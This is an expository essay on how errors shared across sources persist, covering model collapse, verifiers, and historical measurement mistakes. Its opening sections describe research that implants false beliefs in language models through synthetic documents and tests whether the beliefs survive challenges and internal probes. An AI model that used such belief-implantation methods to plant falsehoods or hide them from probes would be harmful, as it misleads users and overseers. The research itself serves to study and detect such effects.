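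| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often not |

The challenges included telling the model that it had just learned something false, asking it to criticise a passage containing the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Putting a false claim in the prompt worked much less well, because models often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that special training made models accept such claims more readily, but they still gave them up when presented with an argument.

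A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The original corpus connects the correct law to much other physics, and the new documents did not replace all of that. Before the training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to each false claim in multiple-choice questions. This probability predicted fairly well which claims the model would adopt, accounting for nearly 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

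The false claims also affected answers to indirect questions. Models that had learned that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F factored in the higher temperature when they estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. This effect was much stronger when the training documents were varied than when they only paraphrased one description, although variety made little difference to answers to direct questions. Real shared errors usually appear in many kinds of document, so a model may learn to apply them widely too.

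Training on a false claim may also change how a model assesses related claims. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model changed its assessment of related claims to fit the implanted one, but also changed its assessment of unrelated claims, which should have stayed the same. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly left the unrelated claims alone but did not always adjust the related ones. If a model adjusts related claims to fit an error, its answers will contain fewer contradictions that could reveal the error.

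Neither warnings nor longer reasoning helped much. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible claims, even though the model could recognise the documents as false when asked. In a separate test, a reasoning model trained on the cake claim noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F. Models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models accepted the false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones.

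### What probes detected

A model might repeat a false claim while still representing it internally as false. Slocum and colleagues looked for this with probes, the kind of classifier Gorbett and colleagues used to study shared errors. They trained the probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. Except for the most obvious falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false.

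They then made the test harder to pass. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the false events dated after the original training data ended and three of the five dated earlier.

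Even a successful detection does not prove that the model still had the correct answer. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe partly detected these words. They also implanted true claims to reduce the problem, but a natural error might not come with such a pattern of wording.

False claims about events after the original training data ended come closest here to a fully shared error, because nothing in that data contradicted them. These were also the claims that the probes failed to detect. However, many of them had seemed plausible to the model from the start. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the false version, in which the event did not happen, was often the more likely guess.

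### Popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a test that researchers at Oxford University and OpenAI released in 2021, uses 817 questions to measure whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the original study, the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, perhaps because they had learned the misconceptions better. *TriEval* (2026) still used some of the questions to compare small open models.

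Some later models have scored higher. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, was truthful on 70.13% of the TruthfulQA questions, although only 63.16% of its answers were informative. The prompt emphasised truthfulness, and another language model judged the answers, so the result is not directly comparable with the original 58%. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes that such tests assume models have not seen the questions. TruthfulQA has been public for five years, so models may have learned some of the answers from the test.

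According to *CHORD* (2026), the common, fluent answer to a TruthfulQA question may be the mistake that the test is meant to expose. But the test's designers could list correct and incorrect answers only because somebody had already corrected each misconception. A model can therefore do well by learning to prefer the correction to the myth when the corpus contains both, and the test cannot include an error that nobody has noticed.

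### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could prefer a correction to a more common myth if it had learned to give reliable sources more weight. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that models can learn to do this.

Researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model on questions and answers about those people. Separate documents stated whom each string stood for. Each statement carried one of two tags, also random strings, called A and B here. Statements tagged A always matched the questions and answers, and statements tagged B never did.

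The researchers then trained the model on statements about new people, without any questions and answers to show which statements were true. It later answered questions about these people better if their statements had tag A. It had learned to absorb more from the source that had been reliable before. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, but it grew with model size. In one test, statements with a new tag improved the model's answers even more than those tagged A, which the researchers could not explain.

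When a model learns to rely on a source, that source's errors can also do more harm. In another version of the experiment, statements with tag A were usually true and statements with tag B were usually false. When A was reliable enough, the model absorbed A's false statements more than B's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted those false statements.

Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they changed the apparent credibility of their synthetic documents. Attributing the false claims to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to how well training instilled the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did make the training less effective on some tests. But their documents all supported the same claim, so the model had little opportunity to learn which institutions were more reliable.

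In the experiment with tags, a source counted as reliable if its statements helped the model predict other text, whether or not they were true. Trusting such sources is useful when most of the other text is correct. But in a corpus from 1955, a textbook that said humans have 48 chromosomes would have helped a model predict the next textbook, while a report of 46 would not. Learning to trust the more predictive source would have strengthened the error on that question.

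## Training on text written by models

Some text generated by language models ends up in the training corpora of later models. Developers produce some of it for this purpose, and web crawlers pick up some along with other pages. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that when each model trains on the output of the one before it, rare features of the original data disappear over the generations. Researchers call this kind of progressive deterioration *model collapse*.

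### How a distribution narrows

The simplest example of model collapse uses a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has just two parameters, a mean and a variance. A program draws $n$ numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to them, draws $n$ numbers from the new curve, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the $n$ numbers most probable. Its mean is the average of the numbers, and its variance is their average squared distance from that average. But a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance tends to be slightly too small. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the size of this bias:

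$$E[\text{new variance}] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) \times \text{old variance}.$$

With 100 numbers in each generation, the curve loses an average of 1% of its variance per generation. After 100 generations, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the original.

Most runs lose more variance than that. A typical run keeps only about 13%, and a few runs that keep much more pull up the average. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the average loss, but *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero eventually. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that averages over many runs can hide the collapse of most of them.

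Each refit also moves the mean a little at random. The steps get smaller as the curve narrows, so the mean eventually settles, about as far from the original mean as a single number drawn from the original curve would be. The last model produces nearly the same number every time, and chance largely determines which number that is.

Refitting narrows the curve but does not correct an initial bias. If the first curve is centred two units too high, later curves will also be two units too high on average, because each refit is as likely to raise the mean as to lower it. Suresh and colleagues stress that the narrowing is slow when samples are large, since the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the sample size $n$.

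### How dissent disappears

A similar process can remove a minority view from a corpus. Suppose 0.1% of documents contain a correct claim, and the next model learns only from a random sample of 1,000 documents. The chance that none of them contains the claim is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, the model has no examples of the claim to reproduce, and neither do later models trained only on its output.

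If each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, the documents will eventually all agree. Suresh and colleagues show that a claim with an initial share of $p_0$ spreads to every document with probability $p_0$ and otherwise disappears. An error in 90% of documents therefore has a 90% chance of becoming a shared error, even though the process does not favour errors over correct claims.

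Claims that appear in many documents last much longer. Their formula gives the chance that a claim survives when it starts out in a small fraction of a very large corpus:

| Documents with the claim at the start | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

These figures are for models that repeat each claim exactly as often as it appears in their corpus. At a sampling temperature below 1, dissent can disappear quickly from a corpus of any size. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two answers, so an error in 60% of documents will be in 69% of the next generation's, and then in 84%, 96% and 99.8%. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that common ways of choosing tokens exaggerate what is typical even if the model has learned its data perfectly.

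In the citation network Greenberg studied, authors ignored the contrary papers, but anyone could still look them up. A model trained only on an earlier model's output has no access to the original documents.

### Keeping the original data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that models need not collapse if developers add model-written data to the original data instead of replacing it. In Turgeman and Tirer's version of the bell-curve example, the program starts with 100 real numbers, keeps everything, and adds only its own output. The expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value, compared with 37% after 100 generations when each generation's data replaces the last.

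Turgeman and Tirer also worked out when the remaining error disappears. In their model, each new batch mixes fresh real data with generated data, and nobody can tell which is which. The fitted curve approaches the true one exactly when

$$\sum_t (\text{real share of batch } t)\times(\text{batch } t\text{'s share of all data so far}) = \infty.$$

If all batches are the same size, the second factor shrinks roughly like $1/t$. Any constant share of real data is then enough, because $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit. The real share can even fall toward zero like $1/\log t$, but not as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

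Convergence to the truth can be very slow, however. If models produce less than half of each batch, the error in the mean shrinks about as fast as it would with real data alone, but above one half it shrinks more slowly. When 90% of each batch is generated, a short calculation from the paper's mathematical model suggests that cutting the mean squared error to a tenth takes about 100,000 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many for real data alone.

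Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse, partly because they define the term differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than if it had been trained on the same amount of natural data. By that definition, the 90% example can count as collapsed for a very long time, even though its error eventually disappears. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small fixed shares of human data are not enough and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. The case for keeping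 the original data is strong, but nobody has established a safe proportion for real language models.

Turgeman and Tirer's theorem also assumes that the real data are unbiased samples of the truth, which human writing is not. Adding new textbooks from 1955 to a corpus would have kept a model close to what people wrote, including the mistaken claim that humans have 48 chromosomes. Keeping human data can preserve dissent, but it cannot supply a correction that no human has written.

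Shabgahi and colleagues changed the training method instead of the data. Their loss function ignores any token the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, because models tend to be especially confident about text they generated themselves. In their experiments, models could tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The method might also preserve minority claims. A model that was 99% sure humans have 48 chromosomes would ignore the number 48 in another document but still learn from a document that gave 46. However, it would also learn from false minority claims.

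### How much new text models write

The severity of these problems depends partly on the share of new web text written by models, which is hard to measure. Shabgahi and colleagues cite a 2022 projection by the research firm Gartner that most new data available for training could be machine-generated by 2030.

A measurement would require a way to recognise model-written text, and Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem. If a detector flags a share $F$ of pages, catches a share $d$ of the model-written ones and wrongly flags a share $e$ of the human ones, the true share is

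$$\frac{F-e}{d-e}.$$

Suppose a detector flags 40% of pages and catches 80% of model-written ones. If it wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, models wrote about 47% of the pages. If it wrongly flags 15%, models wrote about 38%. Researchers can estimate this error rate on pages from before language models were common, but people's writing may have changed since then. Many pages also mix human and model writing, so the estimate depends on what counts as model-written.

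### What a verifier changes

Developers often filter model-written data before training on it. A *verifier* is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects each item. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this filtering in linear regression, where a model estimates how strongly an output depends on its inputs. The model first learns from real data, then generates new data. The verifier has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and keeps the items that are close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. The model then trains again on those items alone. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and the true value, $\theta^*$.

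Their first theorem describes a single round. With one input, and leaving out a small remainder, the model's mean squared error divided by the variance of the noise is

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_1m_3+m_2^2}{\mu^2}.$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of accepted items, and $\mu^2$ grows with the amount of real data. Filtering reduces random error by an amount that depends on $m_2$, which is between 0 and 1. The verifier's bias determines $m_1$ and $m_3$, which are both zero if the verifier is unbiased.

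Before filtering, the error is $1/\mu^2$. Suppose $\mu^2$ is 100, $m_2$ is 0.5 and the verifier accepts very many items. An unbiased verifier lowers the error from 0.01 to 0.0025. If the verifier's bias makes $m_1$ equal to 0.1, this adds 0.01 to the error, so the model would have done better without the extra round. A model that started with less real data could still benefit from the same verifier, because it had more random error to remove.

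The second theorem concerns repeated rounds. After $k$ of them, the model's estimate $\hat\theta^k$ satisfies

$$E\|\hat\theta^k-\theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,E\|\hat\theta^0-\theta_c\|^2 + \text{noise},$$

where $\rho$ is less than 1 and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted items keeps growing. The formula measures the distance to $\theta_c$, not to the truth, so the model ends up with the verifier's value.

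Suppose the true value is 46, the verifier's value is 48, the model's first estimate is 42, and each round halves the estimate's distance from 48. Without noise, the estimates are 42, 45, 46.5, 47.25 and about 47.6. The error falls from 4 to 0.5 in two rounds, then rises toward 2. Developers who stopped after two rounds would see only the improvement. A stricter verifier changes how fast the estimates approach 48, but they still converge to 48. The final error is smaller than the initial error because the model's first estimate was further from the true value than the verifier's.

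Without a verifier, more generated data can reduce the noise in an estimate, but nothing moves the estimate toward the truth. Yi and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. A verifier trained on up to 60,000 real images selected the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each digit. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator scored 21.17 on an image quality measure (lower is better), close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, its output got much worse. The improvement came from information that the verifier had and the generator lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer real images gave smaller gains, and with some of them the generator eventually got worse.

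Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, considered a verifier that accepts answers within $\delta$ of the true value. Repeated rounds then shrink the model's initial error geometrically, provided that $\delta$ is small enough compared with the random variation in the model's answers and enough answers pass. Some variation helps because it gives the verifier better answers to select. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a verifier can reject it but has no correct answer to keep.

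Sheen and Zhou also found that stricter checking can make a model worse. It leaves fewer items to train on, and when developers update only some of the model's parameters, the error can fall and then rise as $\delta$ gets smaller. Their verifier has no bias, so the results do not cover verifiers that share the model's mistakes.

A verifier trained on the same corpus may remove dissenting documents faster than chance would. Suppose a verifier in 1955 accepted every document that gave the human chromosome count as 48, but only one in ten of those that gave it as 46. If few documents gave 46 at first, their share would fall about tenfold with each round of filtering.

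### A phrase from a bad scan

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how a machine's reading error can enter both training data and scientific papers. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" reappeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, apparently because of a separate mistake in translating "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

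To find out which models had learned the phrase, the researchers gave them passages from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They also found that the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers.

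These tests are good evidence that models learned the phrase. It is plausible that models also wrote it into the later papers, but this is unproven, because authors could have copied it from each other or repeated the translation error.

According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a chemist using a pseudonym noticed the phrase and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer, then searched for the phrase and found more examples. A program that checks 130 million articles every week for suspicious wording now looks for it.

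Springer Nature retracted the paper the chemist had found, citing several problems, including nonstandard phrases. Elsevier at first defended the phrase's use in another paper, saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

The phrase was easy to search for because it was odd. A false but plausible number would not stand out. Deleting every document with the phrase from a training corpus would also remove the articles that explain the mistake.

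### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested whether chatbots would repeat an error she deliberately put online. In early 2024, she and her team published two blog posts and two fake research reports about "bixonimania", an eye condition they invented and attributed to blue light from screens. By April, Microsoft's Copilot was calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini and ChatGPT also treated it as real (Smithsonian magazine, *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*).

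Those answers came so soon after the first posts that the chatbots probably found bixonimania by searching the web rather than learning it in training. One of the fake reports, *Bixonimania* (2024), by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, went online on 6 May, too late to have influenced the answers. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, but these early answers do not show that the claim had entered the chatbots' training data.

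The reports contained obvious clues that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that the lead author's name means "the Lying Loser" and that the text describes the whole paper as made up. The abstract of *Bixonimania* also gives the wavelength of its "blue light" as 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red.

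Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) then cited the invention in a real study, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*. They examined 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes and described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. This seemed to fit the invented disease, but the association does not show that blue light causes the darkening.

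Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made chatbots more likely to treat bixonimania as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. The interview includes no measurements to support this. Her team could say with certainty that the condition was fake because they had invented it. The journal retracted the study in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* in April, nearly two years after posting it.

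Language models also invent references, and when authors copy these into papers, later authors and models can copy them again. Osmanovic Thunström mentions reports that fake references in academic papers are increasing exponentially. This increase could occur without such repeated copying, since each author may have got a different fake from a chatbot. Stronger evidence would be several papers citing the same nonexistent work, with later ones copying details from earlier ones. Checking the journal's own archive can expose such a reference, however many papers cite it.

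## Measurements, new documents and scored predictions as outside evidence

What outside evidence shows must depend on whether the claim is true, even when every source in the corpus is wrong. For example, a journal archive can expose an invented reference because the cited article isn't in it.

### Testing whether evidence comes from outside

Let $C$ be everything the corpus contains about a claim and $E$ a new piece of evidence. Then $E$ can reveal an error that the corpus shares only if

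$$P(E \mid \text{claim true}, C) \neq P(E \mid \text{claim false}, C).$$

An outside result, such as a measurement, has one probability if the claim that every source shares is true, and may have another if the claim is false. Both probabilities assume the same corpus, so any difference between them must come from whether the claim is true. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds on the claim by the ratio of the first probability to the second.

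Suppose every guidebook gives a hot spring's temperature as 40°C, but the water is really 55°C. A visitor dips a thermometer in the spring and reads 55. A good thermometer would almost never show 55 in water at 40, so this one reading outweighs all the guidebooks. But if the manufacturer had calibrated the thermometer by putting it in this spring and marking the level as 40, it would show 40 there whatever the real temperature was.

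*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) retells a parable about this that is known among specialists in measurement. A retired ship's captain in Zanzibar fires a gun every day at noon by his watch, which he sets by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The gun and the clocks always agree, but both could be hours off.

Whether a source provides outside evidence depends on where it got its information:

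| Source | Outside evidence about the spring | Only repeats the guidebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Calibrated with melting ice and boiling water | Calibrated to match the published temperature |
| Archive | A bath attendant's own daily readings | An early edition of a guidebook |
| Expert | Has measured the water | Learned the temperature as a student |
| Web search | Finds a live sensor in the spring | Finds more travel pages |

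The expert is the hardest to classify. If the expert measured the water but threw out readings far from 40, the resulting figure mixes outside evidence with the guidebooks' claim. Cytologists made the same mistake when they expected to find 48 chromosomes while counting them in human cells.

### Physical constants and their stated uncertainties

Physicists publish a measured constant with a standard uncertainty, their estimate of how far off the value is likely to be. If these estimates were right and errors followed a bell curve, only 2% of new results would fall more than 2.3 standard uncertainties from the old value. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared old and new results and found that far more than 2% did. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) put the actual share at about 10–40%.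 The blog Overcoming Bias reports how often 98% confidence intervals, which should also miss 2% of the time, actually missed. The rate was 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, and it ranged from 7% to 57% across seven smaller sets, with a median of 14%.

Some of these errors were shared. For example, six measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, all made before 1973, agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Henrion and Fischhoff note that nothing in the experimental procedures explained the change.

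The cause of the error in physicist Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge is known. He watched tiny charged oil drops move through air between two metal plates, with and without a voltage. To calculate the charge from a drop's speed, he needed the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow. The radius calculated from a drop's falling speed is proportional to the square root of the viscosity $\eta$. The drag on the drop is proportional to $\eta$ times the radius, so the calculated charge is proportional to $\eta^{3/2}$. A viscosity 0.4% too low therefore makes the calculated charge 0.6% too low.

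Millikan's value for the electron's charge was about 0.6% too low. According to NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, he had relied almost entirely on a viscosity measurement by one of his students, who had made a subtle experimental mistake. Measuring more drops could not reveal the error, because the same wrong viscosity went into every calculation.

Physicists discovered the problem by measuring the charge without using air at all. The charge needed to deposit one mole of a substance such as silver from a solution, called the Faraday constant $F$, equals the number of atoms in a mole, $N$, times the electron's charge $e$. So

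$$e = \frac{F}{N}.$$

They found $F$ by weighing the silver that a known current deposited, and $N$ by using X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. This gave 4.802 in the units of the time, compared with Millikan's 4.774. When they recalculated Millikan's result with a better value for the viscosity, the two methods agreed.

### Checking Feynman's story

The physicist Richard Feynman told a story in which each new value after Millikan's measurement was "a little bit bigger" than the one before, until the values settled at a higher number. He explained that physicists who got a result far above Millikan's looked for reasons it might be wrong, while those who got one close to Millikan's did not look so hard.

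SciPython, a website about scientific programming, collected the published values. This table shows the experiments up to 1936 from SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021):

| Year | Experimenters | Charge ($10^{-19}$ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1913, 1917 | Millikan | 1.592 ± 0.003 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | 1.592 ± 0.002 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | 1.599 ± 0.005 |
| 1931 | Bearden | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
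| 1935 | Bäcklin | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
| 1935 | Bearden | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
| 1935 | Söderman | 1.603 ± 0.001 |
| 1936 | Kellström | 1.607 ± 0.004 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | 1.585 ± 0.003 |
| | *Modern value* | *1.6022* |

The values rose from Millikan's number to slightly above the modern one between 1928 and 1931, rather than gradually over a long series of experiments as in Feynman's version. The last two experiments in the table landed on opposite sides of the modern value. Feynman's version fits better if one leaves out the later experiments. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), which quotes him, lists only Wadlund, Bäcklin and Bearden as follow-ups, and those three values do rise in order. Of the three, only Wadlund's was close to Millikan's and also differed from the modern value by more than its error bar.

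The error also lasted because Millikan had few competitors. The science historian Gerald Holton told APS Physics that other experiments did not improve on Millikan's result until a decade later. Feynman may still have been right that physicists checked high values more strictly, since we can't tell from published numbers how hard anyone looked for mistakes. But the history of speed of light measurements is better evidence for his explanation.

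### When different methods agree on the wrong value

In 1929 Albert Michelson began a measurement of the speed of light in California, using a rotating mirror. He died early in the project, and two colleagues finished it, with almost 3,000 observations. Other physicists then used a different technique, which compared flickering light that had travelled along paths of different lengths. Isaac gives the results, along with some of those that followed the Second World War:

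| Year | Experimenters | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light, about four standard deviations below the modern value. He later noted that eight of the early results, from six investigators using four completely different methods, had agreed twice as well as expected from their stated uncertainties. There was no obvious reason for four methods to be wrong in the same direction by the same amount.

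Birge's explanation was much like Feynman's. A new precision experiment has many faults at first and gives results far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and fixes the faults one by one until the result is close to the accepted value, and "then he stops!" Any remaining faults are the ones that happen to cancel out.

The choice of data probably made things worse. Birge split the 1935 observations into a "good" group and a "bad" one, and based the uncertainty of 6 km/s on the good group alone. Using all the observations would have given an uncertainty of about 13 km/s, and the modern value would not have looked surprising. Painter made a similar choice when he relied on his "best cell".

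Radar engineers exposed the error because they used the speed of light to calculate positions. During the war, British engineers guided bombers by timing radio signals between the aircraft and ground stations, and found that the official speed gave systematically wrong positions. An error of 17 km/s shifts a distance of 300 kilometres by about 17 metres. Carl Aslakson, surveying with a similar American system, found that its distances disagreed with ground surveys. After checking his equipment, he calculated the speed of light that would make the two agree. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied nearly the same speed. She also found that the discrepancy varied with distance, as it should if the speed was wrong.

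### What comparing laboratories can miss

Laboratories often test their accuracy by measuring the same sample and comparing results. If two of them report $x_1$ and $x_2$ with uncertainties $u_1$ and $u_2$, the usual measure of disagreement is

$$z = \frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}}.$$

When a method adds the same bias to both results, subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, no matter how many laboratories take part. The same happens with judges who share an error.

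These comparisons catch many other errors. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. When laboratories did not know the expected result or each other's values, 12% of the differences between their results were more than five times the combined uncertainty. If the differences followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a million would be that large. The figure was 2.4% in particle physics and 2.0% in medical research, two fields where researchers usually know earlier results. Their expectations may have brought their results closer together, but the fields also differ in how they measure and how carefully they estimate uncertainty, so this comparison can't show how much expectations mattered.

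A *reference standard*, a sample whose true value is known in advance, can reveal a bias that laboratories share. Suppose ten laboratories measure lead in soil with an acid that dissolves only 90% of the lead. If a supplier weighs 100 milligrams of lead into clean soil for each laboratory, all ten will report about 90 and discover the shortfall. This works only if the added lead is as hard to dissolve as the lead in real soil. And if the supplier determined the standard's value with the same acid instead of a balance, the stated value would also be about 90, and the laboratories wouldn't notice the error.

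A method based on a different physical principle can also help detect a shared error, as X-rays did with Millikan's, provided it does not depend on the same doubtful number. Bailey points out that nobody can change all the apparatus, theory and researchers at once. Physicists ran the LEP collider near Geneva for years before they learned that electric trains were affecting their measurements. Current leaking from the railway lines flowed through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and changed its magnetic field.

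Neither remedy prevents researchers from stopping when they reach the expected answer. Physicists use *blind analysis* to prevent this. Someone adds a secret number to the data, the researchers make all their corrections without knowing it, and they subtract it only when they have finished. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a group that measured charges on small metal spheres and got almost exactly plus and minus one third of an electron's charge, as expected from free quarks. After other physicists failed to find free quarks, the group repeated its analysis blind. The charges came out as 0.19 and 0.25, which fitted no major theory.

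Isaac recounts how a Fermilab team measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. An outsider changed the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional secret offset. They removed the clock's offset only after comparing their results and deciding to publish.

A blind result can still be wrong if the apparatus has a fault. The US standards institute NIST spent ten years remeasuring the gravitational constant, which determines how strongly two masses attract each other. A secret number in a sealed envelope kept the physicist Stephan Schlamminger from knowing his result until the end, according to NIST. His team reused, with some modifications, the apparatus that had produced an earlier value at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures in France. *Redetermination of the Gravitational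 Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues, 2026) reports a value nearly 0.03% lower than the French one, a large gap for measurements this precise. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* also calls the new value significantly smaller than some previous ones. Blinding makes it unlikely that the team biased its result toward an expected value, but it does not show which laboratory's value is more accurate.

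### New documents and physical dating

Historians cannot measure a conversation that took place in 1440, so if they doubt every existing account of it, they need other evidence. A newly found document can provide that evidence if its author did not rely on those accounts. A papyrus, for example, can expose a copying mistake only if its line of copying split from the others before a scribe made the mistake.

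New documents can correct names, dates and texts, and add events that every known source omits. They are less useful against errors that people at the time also believed. Historians could learn more about medieval treatments from a newly discovered medical manual from 1300, but its praise of bloodletting would not be evidence that bloodletting worked.

A newly discovered document can also be a forgery based on the existing corpus. In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Adolf Hitler's diaries. Handwriting experts had matched them to other samples, but some of those samples were by the same forger, Konrad Kujau. He had taken much of the content from a published collection of Hitler's speeches and had copied some of its mistakes. Chemical tests showed that the diaries were forged, because the paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers did not use until after the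 war.

Physical dating tests the age of a material without relying on what anyone wrote about it. Living things absorb a small amount of radioactive carbon-14 from the air. After they die, half of it decays every 5,730 years or so. If a sample started with an amount $N_0$ and now has $N$, its age in years is

$$t = \frac{5730}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{N_0}{N}.$$

Early users of radiocarbon dating assumed that the proportion of carbon-14 in the air had never changed, so they used the modern proportion to calculate how much each sample had started with. If the air once had 8% more, every sample from that time would look about 640 years too young, and laboratories that made the same assumption would agree on the wrong date. In the 1960s researchers exposed this problem by radiocarbon dating wood from very old trees, whose age they knew from counting rings. The corrected dates put some of western Europe's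 stone tombs before the Egyptian pyramids. Many archaeologists had thought that the practice of building such tombs spread from the eastern Mediterranean, and the new dates made that very hard to defend.

Dating can show that a document is too young to be genuine, but an old document may still be inaccurate, and its ink may be newer than its parchment.

### Predictions scored after the event

A prediction about an event that has not happened yet cannot copy the answer from an existing source. One common way to score such predictions is the *Brier score*. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $f$, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is the average of

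$$(f-o)^2,$$

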